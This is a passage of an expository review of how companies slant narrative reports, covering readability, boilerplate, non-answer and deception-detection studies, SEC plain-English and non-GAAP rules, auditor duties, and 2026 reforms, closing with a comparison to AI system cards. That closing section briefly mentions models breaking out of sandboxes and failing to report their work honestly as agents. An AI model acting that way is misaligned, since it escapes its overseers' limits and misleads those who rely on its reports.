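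Experiments on news headlines show that even slight difficulty puts some people off. The Shorenstein Center's *Reading Dies in Complexity* describes tests in which simpler headlines in *The Washington Post* got about 1 per cent more clicks than more complex ones. In a follow-up experiment, members of the public paid more attention to the simpler headlines, but professional writers did not. If corporate writers are like journalists in this respect, they may put off ordinary readers without intending to or noticing.

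### How far the experiments apply to annual reports

Online participants and MBA students are imperfect substitutes for small shareholders. Tan and colleagues' students had worked for 13 years on average, and 80 per cent had invested in shares, so they probably understood the release better than many shareholders would. People recruited online are more varied, but they work quickly for little pay. Neither group had savings at stake, and people who do might read more carefully and rely less on how easy the text felt. If so, the experiments overstate the effect of fluency.

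The short texts probably bias the results in the other direction. A participant can finish a four-paragraph release in minutes even if it is badly written, but few nonprofessional readers will finish a whole 10-K. The experiments therefore leave out what may be the main effect of long, hard text, which is that people stop before they reach the bad news. Tan and colleagues also found that changing the order of the two comparisons made no difference to readers' judgements, but in a four-paragraph release even the last fact comes soon after the first.

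Readers can now ask an AI model to summarise a report instead of reading the company's prose. That should remove most of the advantage a company gets from long sentences, as long as the summary includes the bad news. But fluency would still have an effect, because a smoothly written summary should feel reliable even if it is incomplete. The obvious risk is with mixed results. A summary that includes the furniture maker's better-than-forecast result but omits its fall in profit would be easier to read than the worst-written press release, yet leave the reader with a less accurate picture. A study could measure this by giving people the original release, a complete summary, or a summary without the bad comparison, and then asking them which figures had risen and which had fallen, as Tan and colleagues did.

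## Detecting vague, recycled and evasive text by computer

An AI model's summary helps a reader with one report, but researchers need features a computer can count to find out which of several thousand companies write vaguely or dodge questions. Readability and tone scores miss much of this vagueness and evasion, because a short, neutral sentence can still contain almost no information.

### Vague warnings

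Many of the risk factors that companies have had to list in the 10-K since 2005 could apply to any business. The SEC told Eagle Materials, a supplier of building materials, that its warning about market conditions and pension assets was "too broad and generic". Hope, Hu and Lu (2016), in *The benefits of specific risk-factor disclosures*, measured the problem with a simple ratio:

specificity = names and quantities ÷ total words

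Their software picks out seven kinds of item: people, places, organisations, percentages, sums of money, times and dates. Suppose the furniture maker warns, "A significant customer may reduce its orders, which could materially affect our results." That sentence contains none of these items and scores zero. The company could instead write, "Hartley Stores, which bought 18 per cent of our tables in 2025, may cancel its £6 million order in March." This sentence has five specific items in 20 words, so it scores 0.25. The average risk section scored 0.054, or about five items per 100 words.

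The sample covered 14,865 company-years from 2006 to 2011. When the risk section was more specific, share prices moved further, up or down, in the three days around the filing. The effect was small, with one standard deviation of extra specificity adding 0.08 percentage points to an average move of 4 per cent. Most of the effect came from quantities, especially sums of money and dates, while names alone made no significant difference.

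Hope and colleagues tested whether companies with specific risk sections simply have shares that react strongly to every filing. They matched the scores from 2006 with share price moves in 2001 to 2004, before the risk section was compulsory, and found no relation. They also looked at 627 valuations by Morgan Stanley analysts, who give a best and a worst case for each share. When the range between the two is wide, the price should be more likely to end up far from the central forecast. This held only for companies with the most specific risk sections, so the detail seems to have helped analysts judge risk.

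Vagueness has an innocent explanation too. Companies that spent more on research wrote less specifically, presumably because competitors also read the 10-K.

The ratio also does not measure relevance. "On 3 March our chairman, John Reed, visited Leeds" scores well but contains nothing useful to investors. When accounting students rated 94 of the risk sections by hand, their ratings correlated at 0.51 with the software's. That correlation is strong enough for comparing large groups of companies but too weak for judging a single report.

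### Boilerplate

Specificity measures what is missing from a text. Boilerplate measures look for standard wording directly, usually as sequences of four words that turn up in many companies' reports. Lang and Stice-Lawrence (2015), in *Textual analysis and international financial reporting*, used a measure of this kind:

boilerplate = words in sentences that contain a common four-word sequence ÷ total words

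Take two more sentences from the furniture maker:

- "Changes in economic conditions could adversely affect our business."
- "A beetle infestation has closed the forest that supplies most of our oak."

If "could adversely affect our" is common in the industry, all nine words of the first sentence count as boilerplate. The second sentence has 13 words and no common sequence, so 9 of the 22 words are boilerplate, a score of 41 per cent. The beetle sentence contains no name or number, so it would score zero for specificity even though no other company could have written it. The two measures are therefore worth using together.

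Lang and Stice-Lawrence measured boilerplate in annual reports from more than 15,000 companies in 42 countries. Companies with less boilerplate had more liquid shares and more analysts following them. Boilerplate also fell when countries adopted international accounting standards, so some of it reflects the rules a company works under. A company may also reuse wording for reasons unrelated to its results, because its lawyers prefer language that has already held up in court.

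### Recycled reports

Boilerplate measures compare a company with its peers. Cohen, Malloy and Nguyen (2020), in *Lazy Prices*, compared each company's report with its own previous one, using the quarterly and annual filings of US companies. One of their measures, Jaccard similarity, is easy to work out by hand:

similarity = different words that appear in both texts ÷ different words that appear in either

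Suppose last year's report said, "We met all the terms of our bank loan", and this year's says, "We met most of the terms of our bank loan." Together the sentences use ten different words and share eight of them, so their similarity is 0.8.

The study found that companies that changed the wording of their reports did worse afterwards than those that reused it. The changes predicted lower earnings and even bankruptcies. By the highest of several estimates, an investor who bet against the companies that changed their reports and bought those that didn't would have earned 1.88 per cent a month more than the risk justified, or over 22 per cent a year, before trading costs.

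The likely reason is that staff start from last year's text, which the lawyers have already approved, and change it only when they have a reason to. Bad news is a strong reason, because shareholders can sue if the company omits a material fact. Good news creates no such legal pressure, and managers have better places to announce it. A large change is therefore more likely to reflect bad news than good, and most of the changes in the study were negative in tone.

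Share prices did not react when the changed reports came out, which Cohen and colleagues attribute to investor inattention. A reader has to compare two long documents to notice that "all" has become "most", and nothing in the new one shows where to look. This is much better evidence for Bloomfield's argument about the effort of extracting information than Li's share-price results, although Li studied hard words and long reports, not changes.

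The score measures only how much the wording changed. If the furniture maker had written, "As in earlier years, the company complied with its lending covenants", the similarity would have dropped to 0.05 even though the sentence reports nothing new. A company can also mislead readers by repeating last year's reassuring paragraph after its largest customer has left, and that paragraph would get a perfect similarity score.

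### Refusals to answer

On earnings calls, analysts ask for particular facts, so a refusal is easier to identify than an omission from a report. Gow, Larcker and Zakolyukina (2019), in *Non-answers during conference calls*, wrote a program that searches managers' replies for three kinds of phrase: refusals ("we do not disclose those numbers"), claims not to know ("I don't know") and offers to talk after the call. If a manager gives such replies to three of 20 questions, the non-answer rate is 15 per cent.

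They first tested the program on 500 replies that people had already classified. The reported percentages imply that 71 of these were non-answers. The program found 56 of them and wrongly flagged 39 other replies, so about four in ten of its flags were mistakes. They then ran it on about two million questions and answers from 2002 to 2015, and it classed about 11 per cent of the questions as drawing a non-answer.

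Gow, Larcker and Zakolyukina (2021) found, in the published version of *Non‐Answers During Conference Calls*, that managers were more likely to refuse to answer when a question was negative or complex, or asked for more detail. Questions about the company's performance also drew more refusals, but less so when the news was good, as impression management would predict. Managers may also refuse in order to keep information from competitors. In the 2019 draft, they refused questions about products more often than other questions on the same call, and more so where competition was stronger.

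A later study, *Let Me Get Back to You*, used software to learn the phrases from examples and found 1,364 three-word sequences that signal a non-answer. After calls with more of these sequences, share returns were lower and option prices implied larger swings in the share price. None of the sequences is specific to finance, so in principle the list could also be used to detect non-answers in other interviews and hearings.

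Both methods detect a non-answer only when the manager admits to not answering. Suppose an analyst asks the furniture maker how many shops will stock its tables next spring. Both methods would count "We don't give out that number" as a non-answer but miss "We feel very good about our retail partners", which is more evasive.

### Lie detection

Vague, recycled or evasive text need not be dishonest, but a few researchers have tried to detect dishonesty itself. Larcker and Zakolyukina (2012), in *Detecting Deceptive Discussions in Conference Calls*, studied 17,150 samples of chief executives' speech and 16,032 of chief financial officers', from calls held between September 2003 and May 2007. They labelled a call deceptive if the company later restated the accounts under discussion and the restatement looked serious. Their loosest definition covered about 14 per cent of calls, while the strictest,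 which required SEC action over fraud or material misstatement, covered fewer than 2 per cent.

A statistical model then estimated the odds of deception from 19 features, mostly counts of different kinds of words. Chief executives and financial officers both used more phrases like "you know" and "everybody knows" on deceptive calls. Deceptive chief executives also used extremely positive words more often and anxious words less often. Deceptive financial officers used more negations such as "no" and "not", at least under the looser definitions of deception. Theories of lying had predicted several conflicting patterns, so the study is more useful for finding possible signs of deception than for testing any theory.

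The abstract's statement that the models beat a random guess by "6–16%" refers to a ranking test, not accuracy. The test measures how often a model rates a randomly chosen deceptive call as more suspicious than a randomly chosen truthful one. Guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time. The model for financial officers was right 67 per cent of the time under the strictest definition, and the weakest model was right 57 per cent of the time. These results were at least as good as those of established models based on accounting figures, which suggests the task is hard.

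Here is what 67 per cent means in practice. Larcker and Zakolyukina report results for a cut-off that flags roughly the most suspicious tenth of calls. At that setting, the model caught 27.3 per cent of the deceptive calls by financial officers and wrongly flagged 9.71 per cent of the truthful ones. By the strictest definition, 1.72 per cent of calls were deceptive. For 10,000 calls, that gives:

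| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive | 47 | 125 | 172 |
| Truthful | 954 | 8,874 | 9,828 |
| Total | 1,001 | 8,999 | 10,000 |

About 95 per cent of the calls the model flags are truthful, or roughly 20 for each deceptive call it catches. The model classifies 89.2 per cent of all calls correctly, but a program that never flagged any would classify 98.3 per cent correctly. The non-answer program had the same accuracy as the deception model, but more than half of its flags were correct, because non-answers are far more common than proven fraud. For half of its flags to be correct while it still caught 47 of the 172 deceptive calls, the deception model would have to flag fewer than one truthful call in 200, instead of about one in ten.

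Some of the 954 false alarms may be real deceptions that nobody discovered, or restatements that the SEC did not pursue. Some calls labelled deceptive may also have been honest, because the label assumes that executives knew the accounts were wrong. The researchers tested the model on calls it had not been trained on, but they split the calls at random, so calls by the same executive could appear in both the training and test sets. The model may therefore have partly learned to recognise speakers.

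Language Log's *Linguistic Deception Detection*, written after a newspaper article about software meant to detect lies in speech, called an earlier draft of the study "a terrific piece of work". That praise seems fair. The study found real differences between groups of calls, but it is far from providing a way to judge whether one person is lying.

Scientific papers resemble technical reports more than executives' speeches do, because co-authors describe methods and results in writing and revise the text together. *Linguistic Obfuscation in Fraudulent Science* (Markowitz and Hancock, 2016) compared 253 papers retracted for fraudulent data with 253 unretracted papers and 62 retracted for other reasons, such as ethics violations. It combined readability, jargon, abstract wording, causal terms and positive emotion into one obfuscation score. The fraudulent papers scored higher than both other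 groups. Papers with higher scores also cited more references, which may make them take more work to check.

The comparison with other retracted papers suggests that the pattern is related to fraud and not to sloppy work in general. But the score separated fraudulent papers from genuine ones only slightly better than chance. Fraud is also much rarer in journals than in the sample, where it makes up almost half the papers, so the base-rate problem would be at least as bad as it is for earnings calls.

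### Language models as measuring tools

A language model processes whole sentences, so it could in principle detect that "we feel very good about our retail partners" doesn't answer the question. Researchers have also used these models to measure things that word counts can't.

Kim, Muhn and Nikolaev (2023), in *Bloated Disclosures*, asked ChatGPT to summarise management discussion sections and transcripts of earnings calls. They set no length limit and measured how far each text shrank:

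bloat = (original length − summary length) ÷ original length

Bloat is the share of a text's length that is removed when it is summarized, so a 4,000-word management discussion cut to 1,000 words has a bloat of 0.75. The summaries were often more than 70 per cent shorter than the originals. Summarizing made positive texts more positive and negative ones more negative, and the summaries explained share price reactions better than the full texts did. Companies with more bloated reports had more information asymmetry between investors.

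That last finding could reflect obfuscation, or a rule that makes companies repeat themselves. A summary can also be short because it omits something important. The share price test is reassuring only on average, so it can't rule out such an omission in a particular summary.

*Using GPT to Measure Business Complexity* (Bernard, Blankespoor and colleagues, 2023) measures how complex a company's business is. Companies have to attach a standard electronic tag to each amount in their accounts to show what kind of item it is. The researchers trained a language model to predict these tags from the surrounding text, and treated a company as more complex when the model was less sure of its predictions. A loan that converts into shares under five conditions, for example, is harder to tag than a plain bank loan.

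This measure could help supply the benchmark that tests for obfuscation in annual reports have lacked. If two companies are equally complex but one writes a management discussion that is much harder to read, complexity is not a good explanation for the difference. The benchmark isn't fully independent, though, because the model relies on notes that the company wrote, and badly explained notes could distort the result.

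Language models also have problems that word lists don't. Their results depend on the prompt: "Summarise this report" and "Summarise this report and keep every figure" will give different bloat scores for the same document. This matters less if a researcher only ranks companies using one prompt, but someone should check that the ranking stays the same when the prompt is reworded. Results also depend on the model, which its developer may withdraw before anyone can repeat the study. A language model needs to be tested against replies that people have classified, just as Gow and colleagues tested their list of phrases against 500 such replies.

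A more serious problem is that the model's training data may cover what happened after the text was written. A model asked whether Enron's letter for 2000 sounds honest will draw on many accounts of the bankruptcy. Sarkar and Vafa (2024), in *Lookahead Bias in Pretrained Language Models*, gave a model earnings calls from late 2019 and asked it what risks the companies faced. Some of its answers mentioned Covid-19, which nobody on the calls could have known about. In a study that claims to predict results from text, this kind of leak would be mistaken for forecasting skill.

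Researchers can remove names and dates, but a model may still identify Enron from a description of its business. It is safer to test only on reports published after the model's training data ends. That leaves a short sample, and it means a long wait for a measure like abnormal tone, because the results of interest can take up to three years to appear.

### Companies that write for machines

All these measures depend on the assumption that companies write for people and don't know what the software is counting. Cao, Jiang, Yang and Zhang (2023), in *How to Talk When a Machine Is Listening*, show that this assumption is no longer safe. They used the SEC's download records to work out which companies' filings were mostly fetched by automated programs. Companies that could expect more machine readers produced files that were easier for software to process, for example with tables that are simple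 to extract.

After Loughran and McDonald published their list of negative financial words in 2011, companies with many machine readers also began to use fewer of the words on it. Their use of negative words from the older Harvard list did not fall in the same way. Better news should have made both kinds of word rarer, so these companies seem to have been avoiding the words that investors' software counted. The furniture maker could improve its tone score by replacing "we made a loss" with "earnings were below break-even", which tells a human reader the same thing.

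Companies can game the other measures too. A company can raise its specificity by adding dates and place names, or lower its non-answer rate by changing the subject instead of refusing to answer. It can also hide a meaningful change by rewording the whole report every year. That rewording used to take staff and lawyers a lot of time, but a language model can now do it in minutes.

In *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society*, Liang and colleagues (2025) estimated that by late 2024 up to 24 per cent of the text in corporate press releases was written or substantially altered by AI. They based this on shifts in word frequencies across many documents. That method is more reliable than judging documents one at a time, but it can't show which companies used AI. The press releases covered many kinds of announcement, so the share in annual reports, where lawyers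 check each line, could be quite different.

AI drafting probably affects some measures more than others. Deception models detect signs of strain in how a person speaks, which a script written by software may not contain. AI drafting could also shrink the gap in readability between good and bad years without making companies any more open. The similarity measure works because changing a report has taken effort, so it should weaken if companies start redrafting their reports from scratch each year. Specificity may hold up better, since software can polish a sentence about a lost customer but can't truthfully add the customer's name or the size of the order unless the company provides them.

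## Plain-language rules and outside checks on narrative text

A company that knows which words investors' software counts can avoid them, and it can get around a writing rule in much the same way. Regulators have tried rules on wording and prominence, checks by auditors, and liability for misleading readers, but each addresses only some of the practices. For example, a rule on wording can make a company split up a long sentence about a lost customer, but it doesn't stop the company from leaving the customer out of the report.

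### The SEC's plain English rule

An internal SEC study, the Wheat Report, concluded in 1969 that the average investor could not readily understand a complicated prospectus, as Li recounts. Nearly thirty years later, the SEC's *Plain English Disclosure* (1998) told companies how to write the parts that investors read first. From October 1998, the cover pages, summary and risk factors of a prospectus had to follow six principles:

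- short sentences
- definite, concrete, everyday language
- the active voice
- complicated information set out in tables or bullet points where that can be done
- no lawyers' jargon or specialist business vocabulary
- no double or triple negatives

The rest of the prospectus only had to be clear, concise and understandable. For that part, the SEC told companies to avoid vague boilerplate, unexplained passages copied from legal documents, and repetition.

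The SEC had some power to enforce this. A company can't sell new shares to the public until its registration takes effect, and if the company asked for an earlier date, SEC staff had to consider whether it had made a genuine effort to write plainly. Staff have no such leverage over annual reports. The 1998 rule didn't cover annual reports or other periodic reports, or the proxy statements for annual meetings, according to FindLaw's *New SEC Plain English Disclosure Rules*. The SEC extended the rules to periodic reports in 2005, according to a passage quoted in IR Impact's *Are issuers heeding SEC guidelines on clear writing?* (2016). The rules still didn't cover letters to shareholders and earnings press releases, where managers have the most freedom.

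After reading the public comments, the SEC also decided against limiting the length of the summary, limiting the number of risk factors, or requiring companies to put the most important risks first. Without an ordering requirement, the furniture maker can describe its dependence on one customer in short, plain sentences and still put it thirtieth in a list of forty risks.

More than 75 companies had tried plain English in a pilot programme. The SEC asked nine of them about it, and the six that replied had shortened their documents by 11 per cent on average. One of the six cut its prospectus by 35 per cent and reported spending 75 per cent longer on it. Without that company, the average is about 6 per cent.

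### What companies wrote afterwards

*Regulating Substance Through Form* (McClane, 2018) provides the most detailed evidence on the rule, from 2,255 prospectuses for initial public offerings. McClane gave each prospectus a single score based on how often it followed or broke the SEC's style advice. He measured boilerplate separately, as the overlap between a prospectus and others from the same industry in the preceding year, and found an average overlap of 37 per cent.

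Scores rose steeply after the SEC announced the rule in January 1998, even in sections the rule did not cover. They peaked in mid-2000 and then drifted down in every section except the one on how the company would use the money. In the management discussion, they fell well below their pre-rule level. Boilerplate declined from 1998 until 2003 and then increased again. The average prospectus grew from just under 40,000 words in 1996 to just over 100,000 in 2010.

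Annual reports followed a similar course. Their median Fog score in Li's data fell after 1999 and rose again after 2002. The rule did not yet apply to 10-Ks, but the SEC had encouraged companies to write all their filings plainly. In *Regulation and financial disclosure*, a study of prospectuses and 10-Ks from 1994 to 2009, Loughran and McDonald (2014) ask, among other questions, whether encouragement alone changes how managers write. Li's figures suggest a brief effect at most, and other changes in those years could also explain them.

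McClane found no link between following the rule and higher legal fees or slower share sales, so expense and delay don't seem to explain why companies gave up plain writing. He suggests that compliance may have slipped once the SEC and lawyers stopped paying attention, or that the SEC was unwilling or unable to enforce a rule about something as subjective as style.

In a second attempt, which may have backfired, the SEC told companies in 2003 to stop using cut-and-paste language in the management discussion. McClane found that copying then increased more in that section than in the rest of the prospectus when he followed the banks selling the shares and those banks' lawyers from one deal to the next, but he found no effect when he followed the issuing companies' lawyers. One explanation he offers is that lawyers who expected closer scrutiny reused wording that had already passed it.

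Another objection is that the management discussion was also subject to new technical requirements after the Enron scandal. McClane answers that those requirements did not mention boilerplate. His answer isn't fully convincing, because he suggests that the requirements encouraged copying in other sections.

Investors may care about compliance, since weaker compliance went with more underpricing. Underpriced shares are sold for less than the market would have paid, often because investors are unsure about the company. But the link between underpricing and the plain English score itself was not statistically significant.

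### Following the rule without being clearer

The SEC once considered using the Fog index to identify badly written documents, according to Loughran and McDonald. Two invented accounts of the same event show what could go wrong:

- "We lost a customer this year. We wish it well. We also won forty new ones."
- "Hartley Stores, our largest customer, took its orders elsewhere in March, which removed 18 per cent of our revenue."

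The first has a Fog score of 4.6 and the second 11.8. The first also follows most of the SEC's six principles, with short, active sentences and no jargon or double negatives. But a reader would probably conclude that the business is growing. Only the principle requiring definite, concrete language counts against it, and that principle is the hardest for software to check. McClane notes that whether a word is concrete or vague depends on context.

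Companies may also respond to stricter rules by changing how they conceal information. *Narrative reporting*, a review by Michelon, Trojanowski and Sealy based on work for the UK's Financial Reporting Council, cites a 2008 study of compulsory environmental disclosures by Criado-Jiménez and colleagues. In that study, as regulation and enforcement improved, companies found it harder to ignore the requirements and hid information in increasingly complex ways. The review also points out that most disclosure mandates let managers decide what the text contains.

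### Which profit figure comes first

Rules on prominence are easier to apply, because anyone can see which of two figures comes first. In 2003 the SEC introduced two rules for profit figures that depart from GAAP, the standard US accounting rules. Regulation G requires a company that publishes such a figure to show how it differs from the nearest GAAP figure, and not to mislead. Item 10(e) of Regulation S-K, the SEC's rulebook for the non-financial parts of company reports, requires companies to give the GAAP figure "equal or greater prominence" in SEC filings and earnings press releases.

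According to a history by the law firm Hogan Lovells, the prominence requirement attracted little debate when the SEC proposed it, and the staff at first published little guidance on what it meant. Later guidance is much more specific. Mondaq's *SEC Issues New and Revised Non-GAAP Compliance and Disclosure Interpretations* lists practices that break the requirement. A company may not call its own profit figure a "record" without an equally prominent description of the GAAP figure, or graph its own figure without an equally prominent graph of the GAAP one. An earnings release that repeated the "record $1.3 billion" claim from Enron's letter would break the first of these rules.

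Deloitte's *3.4 Non-GAAP Financial Measures and Key Metrics* reproduces a letter in which SEC staff told a company that had discussed adjusted EBITDA (a profit figure before interest, tax and several other costs) ahead of its net loss to put the GAAP results first. The rule behind such demands, Item 10(e), requires equal prominence but, as JD Supra points out, doesn't state that GAAP figures must come first. The order is the staff's interpretation, and the SEC does not treat staff interpretations as rules.

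Many companies have ignored the prominence rule. *Disclosure Prominence and the Quality of Non-GAAP Earnings* examined companies that reported their own version of earnings per share between 2003 and 2016, and found that a large proportion put that figure before the GAAP one. These companies tended to have higher-quality non-GAAP reporting. Companies therefore seem to use prominence partly to direct readers to a useful number, as the incremental information school would expect. Strict enforcement would prevent companies from leading with informative figures as well as flattering ones.

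Prominence rules also rest on the assumption that readers will be properly informed if both figures are on the page, which SEC staff no longer accept in every case. In December 2022 guidance, quoted in LexBlog's *SEC Updates Non-GAAP Financial Measures Guidance* (2023), they wrote that a measure can be so misleading that even a detailed explanation of every adjustment would not cure it. Insight Magazine reports that non-GAAP measures remain among the most frequent topics in SEC comment letters, and that auditors scrutinise them less than they do the accounts.

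### What auditors do with the prose

Auditors must read the rest of the annual report, which their standards call "other information", and consider whether it is materially inconsistent with the audited accounts. This duty appears in both the international standard, ISA 720 (Revised), and the US one, AS 2710, from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. ISA 720 also requires auditors to compare the text with what they learned during the audit. Neither standard requires them to verify the text or give an opinion on it.

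Suppose the furniture maker's annual report contains three claims:

- "Sales rose 8 per cent." The auditor compares this with the accounts and will catch an error.
- "Our relationships with major customers remain strong." The accounts cannot confirm this, but an auditor who has seen the letter in which Hartley Stores ended its contract knows that it is misleading. Under ISA 720 the comparison with audit knowledge should bring this out. Under AS 2710 the auditor has to act on a material misstatement of fact that he or she notices, but the main comparison is with the accounts.
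- "Shoppers love our new range." The auditor probably has nothing to compare this with and can leave it alone.

An auditor who finds a material error asks the company to correct it. If the company refuses, the auditor can describe the problem in the audit report or resign.

ISA 720 could apply to some impression management, because its definition of a misstatement includes text that misleads by omitting or obscuring information needed to understand a matter in the report. In theory, an auditor could object to bad news being placed on page 150 if the chairman's letter had raised the same subject and given the wrong impression. But the auditor would have to judge that the obscurity was material, and tell the client so, based only on reading the text, with no test to support the judgment.

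The duty also doesn't cover earnings press releases, where Huang, Teoh and Zhang found that unusually positive language was followed by poor results. And it failed at Enron. US auditors already had to read the annual report to shareholders in 2001, yet Enron's went out with the inflated net income figure in its letter.

### Limited and reasonable assurance

A company can pay for a more thorough check, called assurance, which has two levels. Companies most often do this for their sustainability reports. The table shows what each level might involve if the furniture maker claims that it cut its energy use by 12 per cent. It also shows how an auditor would read the same claim in the annual report.

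| Type of check | Typical work on the claim | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Reading other information | Compares the claim with the accounts and with knowledge from the audit | No opinion on the claim |
| Limited assurance | Asks staff how they calculated the figure and considers whether it is plausible given the factory's output | Nothing has come to the practitioner's attention to suggest that the claim is materially wrong |
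| Reasonable assurance | Also tests how the company records energy use and traces a sample of readings to bills | In the practitioner's opinion, the claim is materially correct |

The financial audit gives reasonable assurance. Limited assurance is cheaper but more likely to miss an error, and non-accountants may not realise how much weaker its conclusion is when it says "nothing has come to our attention".

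A claim can pass at either level and still mislead. The furniture maker's energy use may have dropped only because it closed a factory and bought finished tables from a supplier instead. ISSA 5000, an international standard for this work, partly addresses this problem. It applies to reporting periods that begin on or after 15 December 2026. Under the standard, the criteria used to prepare the report must be neutral, meaning free from bias, and the practitioner must watch for signs that managers have slanted the information. The practitioner can therefore object to a list of successes with no setbacks, but there is still no benchmark for how many setbacks a neutral report would have included, so someone has to decide.

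It is hard to tell whether assurance changes what companies write. Companies have mostly bought it voluntarily for their sustainability reports, and those with a good record and careful staff have the least to fear from a check. Their reports might be better than other companies' even without assurance. A more convincing study would compare drafts from before and after the assurance provider's review, but companies seldom publish drafts.

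Michelon and colleagues cite two studies of other kinds of check. Osma and Guillamon-Saorin found in 2011 that companies with strong corporate governance did less impression management in their results press releases. Cooper and Slack compared what water companies in England and Wales wrote about leaks between 2005 and 2012 with the figures published by their regulator, Ofwat. When companies missed Ofwat's target, they markedly changed how much they wrote about leaks and how they presented it, in ways consistent with impression management. Ofwat's independent figures allowed outsiders to detect the slanted text, though they did not prevent it.

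### Lawsuits over true statements

A company can be liable under Rule 10b-5 for a literally true statement that misleads because of what it leaves out. US courts have held that describing a risk as only a possibility can mislead when it has already happened. Writing "A significant customer may reduce its orders" therefore exposes a company to legal risk if its customer Hartley Stores has already left.

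Under the buried facts doctrine, a court can also treat a disclosure as misleading if the company put material information in a footnote or appendix that obscures its significance. The SEC mentioned the doctrine in 1998 to reassure companies that leaving something out of a summary would not automatically trigger it. Complete silence is safer, because the US Supreme Court held in *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024) that an omission violates the part of Rule 10b-5 that covers misleading statements only if it makes something the company did say misleading.

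These rules give lawyers a reason to add text, because a missing warning can cost the company millions and an unnecessary one costs almost nothing. When the SEC proposed plain English, the American Bar Association and the Securities Industry Association argued that it should be voluntary, because companies might leave out something material while simplifying. They and others asked for legal protection for the simplified sections, but the SEC refused. Groups representing public companies and mutual funds argued that clear writing would reduce liability because fewer investors would misunderstand it. The companies in the pilot generally expected no reduction, because they thought investors sue over what a document discloses, not how it is worded.

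The law on forecasts also encourages caution, but not boilerplate. Since 1995, US companies have had some protection from lawsuits over forecasts that turn out wrong, provided that they include meaningful warnings. Court decisions quoted by McClane require the warnings to be "substantive and tailored" to the forecast and reject general lists of risks. A rational lawyer would therefore write long, specific warnings, but many companies keep theirs general, perhaps because specific warnings help competitors, or because nobody wants to be the first to depart from tested wording.

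The size of liability's effect on length and hedging is uncertain. Lawyers clearly believe that liability makes reports longer and more hedged, and the argument is plausible, but Dyer, Lang and Stice-Lawrence found that changes in companies' exposure to lawsuits explained little of the growth in the length of 10-Ks. Liability may affect how companies word a warning more than how many subjects they cover.

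In the UK, by contrast, directors are liable to the company for a misleading strategic report (the UK counterpart of the management discussion) only if they knew that a statement was untrue or misleading, were reckless about whether it was, or dishonestly concealed a material fact. That should give directors less reason to hedge, though they also have less to fear if they slant the text carelessly.

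### The rules in late 2026

US regulators are trying to shorten company reports. In January 2026 the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, announced a review of all of Regulation S-K. DLA Piper's *SEC Proposes Comprehensive Reform Of Regulation S-K* (2026) summarises his argument that companies disclose so much immaterial information that it may obscure the material facts. His argument resembles the obfuscation hypothesis, except that he blames the rules instead of the managers.

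Several proposals have followed. A&O Shearman's *The SEC’s Public Company Agenda* (2026), published in late November, expects final rules in early 2027. The ones that matter most for narrative reporting are:

- Companies could file one half-yearly report instead of three quarterly ones.
- Only companies worth at least $2 billion would face the full disclosure requirements, up from $700 million. The SEC estimates that 81 per cent of reporting companies would fall below the new line, and these would no longer need an auditor's report on their internal controls.
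- The SEC would withdraw its climate disclosure rules, as it proposed in *Rescission of Climate-Related Disclosure Rules* (2026).
- Disclosures about executive pay would become shorter and depend more on general principles, under a proposal from November.
- The SEC would eliminate the glossy annual report, according to Beyoud (2026), in *SEC moves to scrap rules on shareholder proxy proposals*.

Under the last proposal, companies could presumably still publish a letter to shareholders. But if they no longer sent it out with the audited accounts, the auditor might have no duty to read it.

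Shorter reports would leave less room to hide bad news, but relying more on general principles would give managers more choice about what to include. The SEC has not yet proposed any significant change to securities litigation, so companies would have fewer required topics but the same legal reasons to hedge. A&O Shearman also doubts that the changes would outlast the current administration, which has about two years left.

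UK and EU law address balance more directly. Both require managers to give a fair review of the business, with a balanced and comprehensive analysis of its performance. The auditor must report whether that review is consistent with the accounts. The UK's corporate governance code also calls for the boards of listed companies to confirm that the annual report as a whole is "fair, balanced and understandable". These are the only duties covered here that directly address impression management, but the board that confirms the report is balanced is also responsible for the report.

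The EU has also cut back its requirements for sustainability reports. In December 2025, its negotiators agreed to limit compulsory reporting to companies with more than 1,000 employees and over €450 million in turnover. They kept limited assurance and dropped the plan to move to reasonable assurance later.

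## Whether AI system cards resemble annual reports

AI developers publish a system card with a new model. Like the prose in an annual report, it is the company's own account of its results. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that many people still call these documents "model cards", the older term. Samadi (2026), in *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*, describes how the documents grew from short descriptions of a model into public arguments for releasing it.

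### What a system card contains

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) cover mostly the same topics. The table lists the main parts of a system card and a rough counterpart to each in corporate reporting.

| Part of the card | What the developer reports | Rough counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Summary | Main findings and overall level of risk | Letter to shareholders |
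| Training | The data and methods behind the model | Description of the business |
| Dangerous capabilities | Whether the model could help with weapons, hacking or AI research enough to reach a risk threshold | Terms of a loan, which have consequences if the company breaks them |
| Safeguards | Filters, monitoring and limits on access | Internal controls |
| Responses to users | Refusals, false statements, and answers about subjects such as self-harm | Risk factors |
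| Behaviour as an agent | Whether the model obeys restrictions and reports its work honestly when it carries out tasks on a computer | Risk factors |

Google DeepMind split this material for Gemini 3 Pro into a short model card, a longer report on risk thresholds and a supplement on test methods, according to Samadi. The card states that the model reached none of Google's "Critical Capability Levels", but readers have to open the longer report to find out what those levels are. Meta put everything for its Muse Spark model in one report, which describes the risks before and after safeguards.

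The developer writes the card and runs many of the tests in it, but outsiders also contribute. The UK AI Security Institute, METR (a nonprofit that tests AI models) and Frontier Design tested the model behind Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Still, TAIRC points out in *Model Cards, System Cards, and Evaluation Reports* that a card is the developer's own disclosure, and that discussing safety in it does not amount to independent assurance.

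Readers of a system card include regulators, researchers, journalists and businesses deciding whether to use the model. The card's findings also affect what the developer does. Anthropic, for example, released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections because it could not rule out that the model had reached a threshold for help with weapons.

### Five premises

Five things have to be true for methods from accounting research to work on system cards:

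1. The developer knows more about the model than its readers do.
2. It gains if readers form a favourable impression.
3. It chooses the wording.
4. Readers have little time.
5. There is a known quantity of bad news to compare the text with.

Developers know more about their models than readers of system cards do. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Centre for AI Security and Safety at Simula, a Norwegian research institute, reports that outsiders cannot reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results because these depend on internal test software, large computing budgets or settings that customers can't use. Still, anyone with access to a released model can question it, whereas a shareholder can't inspect a furniture maker's order book. The knowledge gap is widest for unreleased models and for what developers do with them internally.

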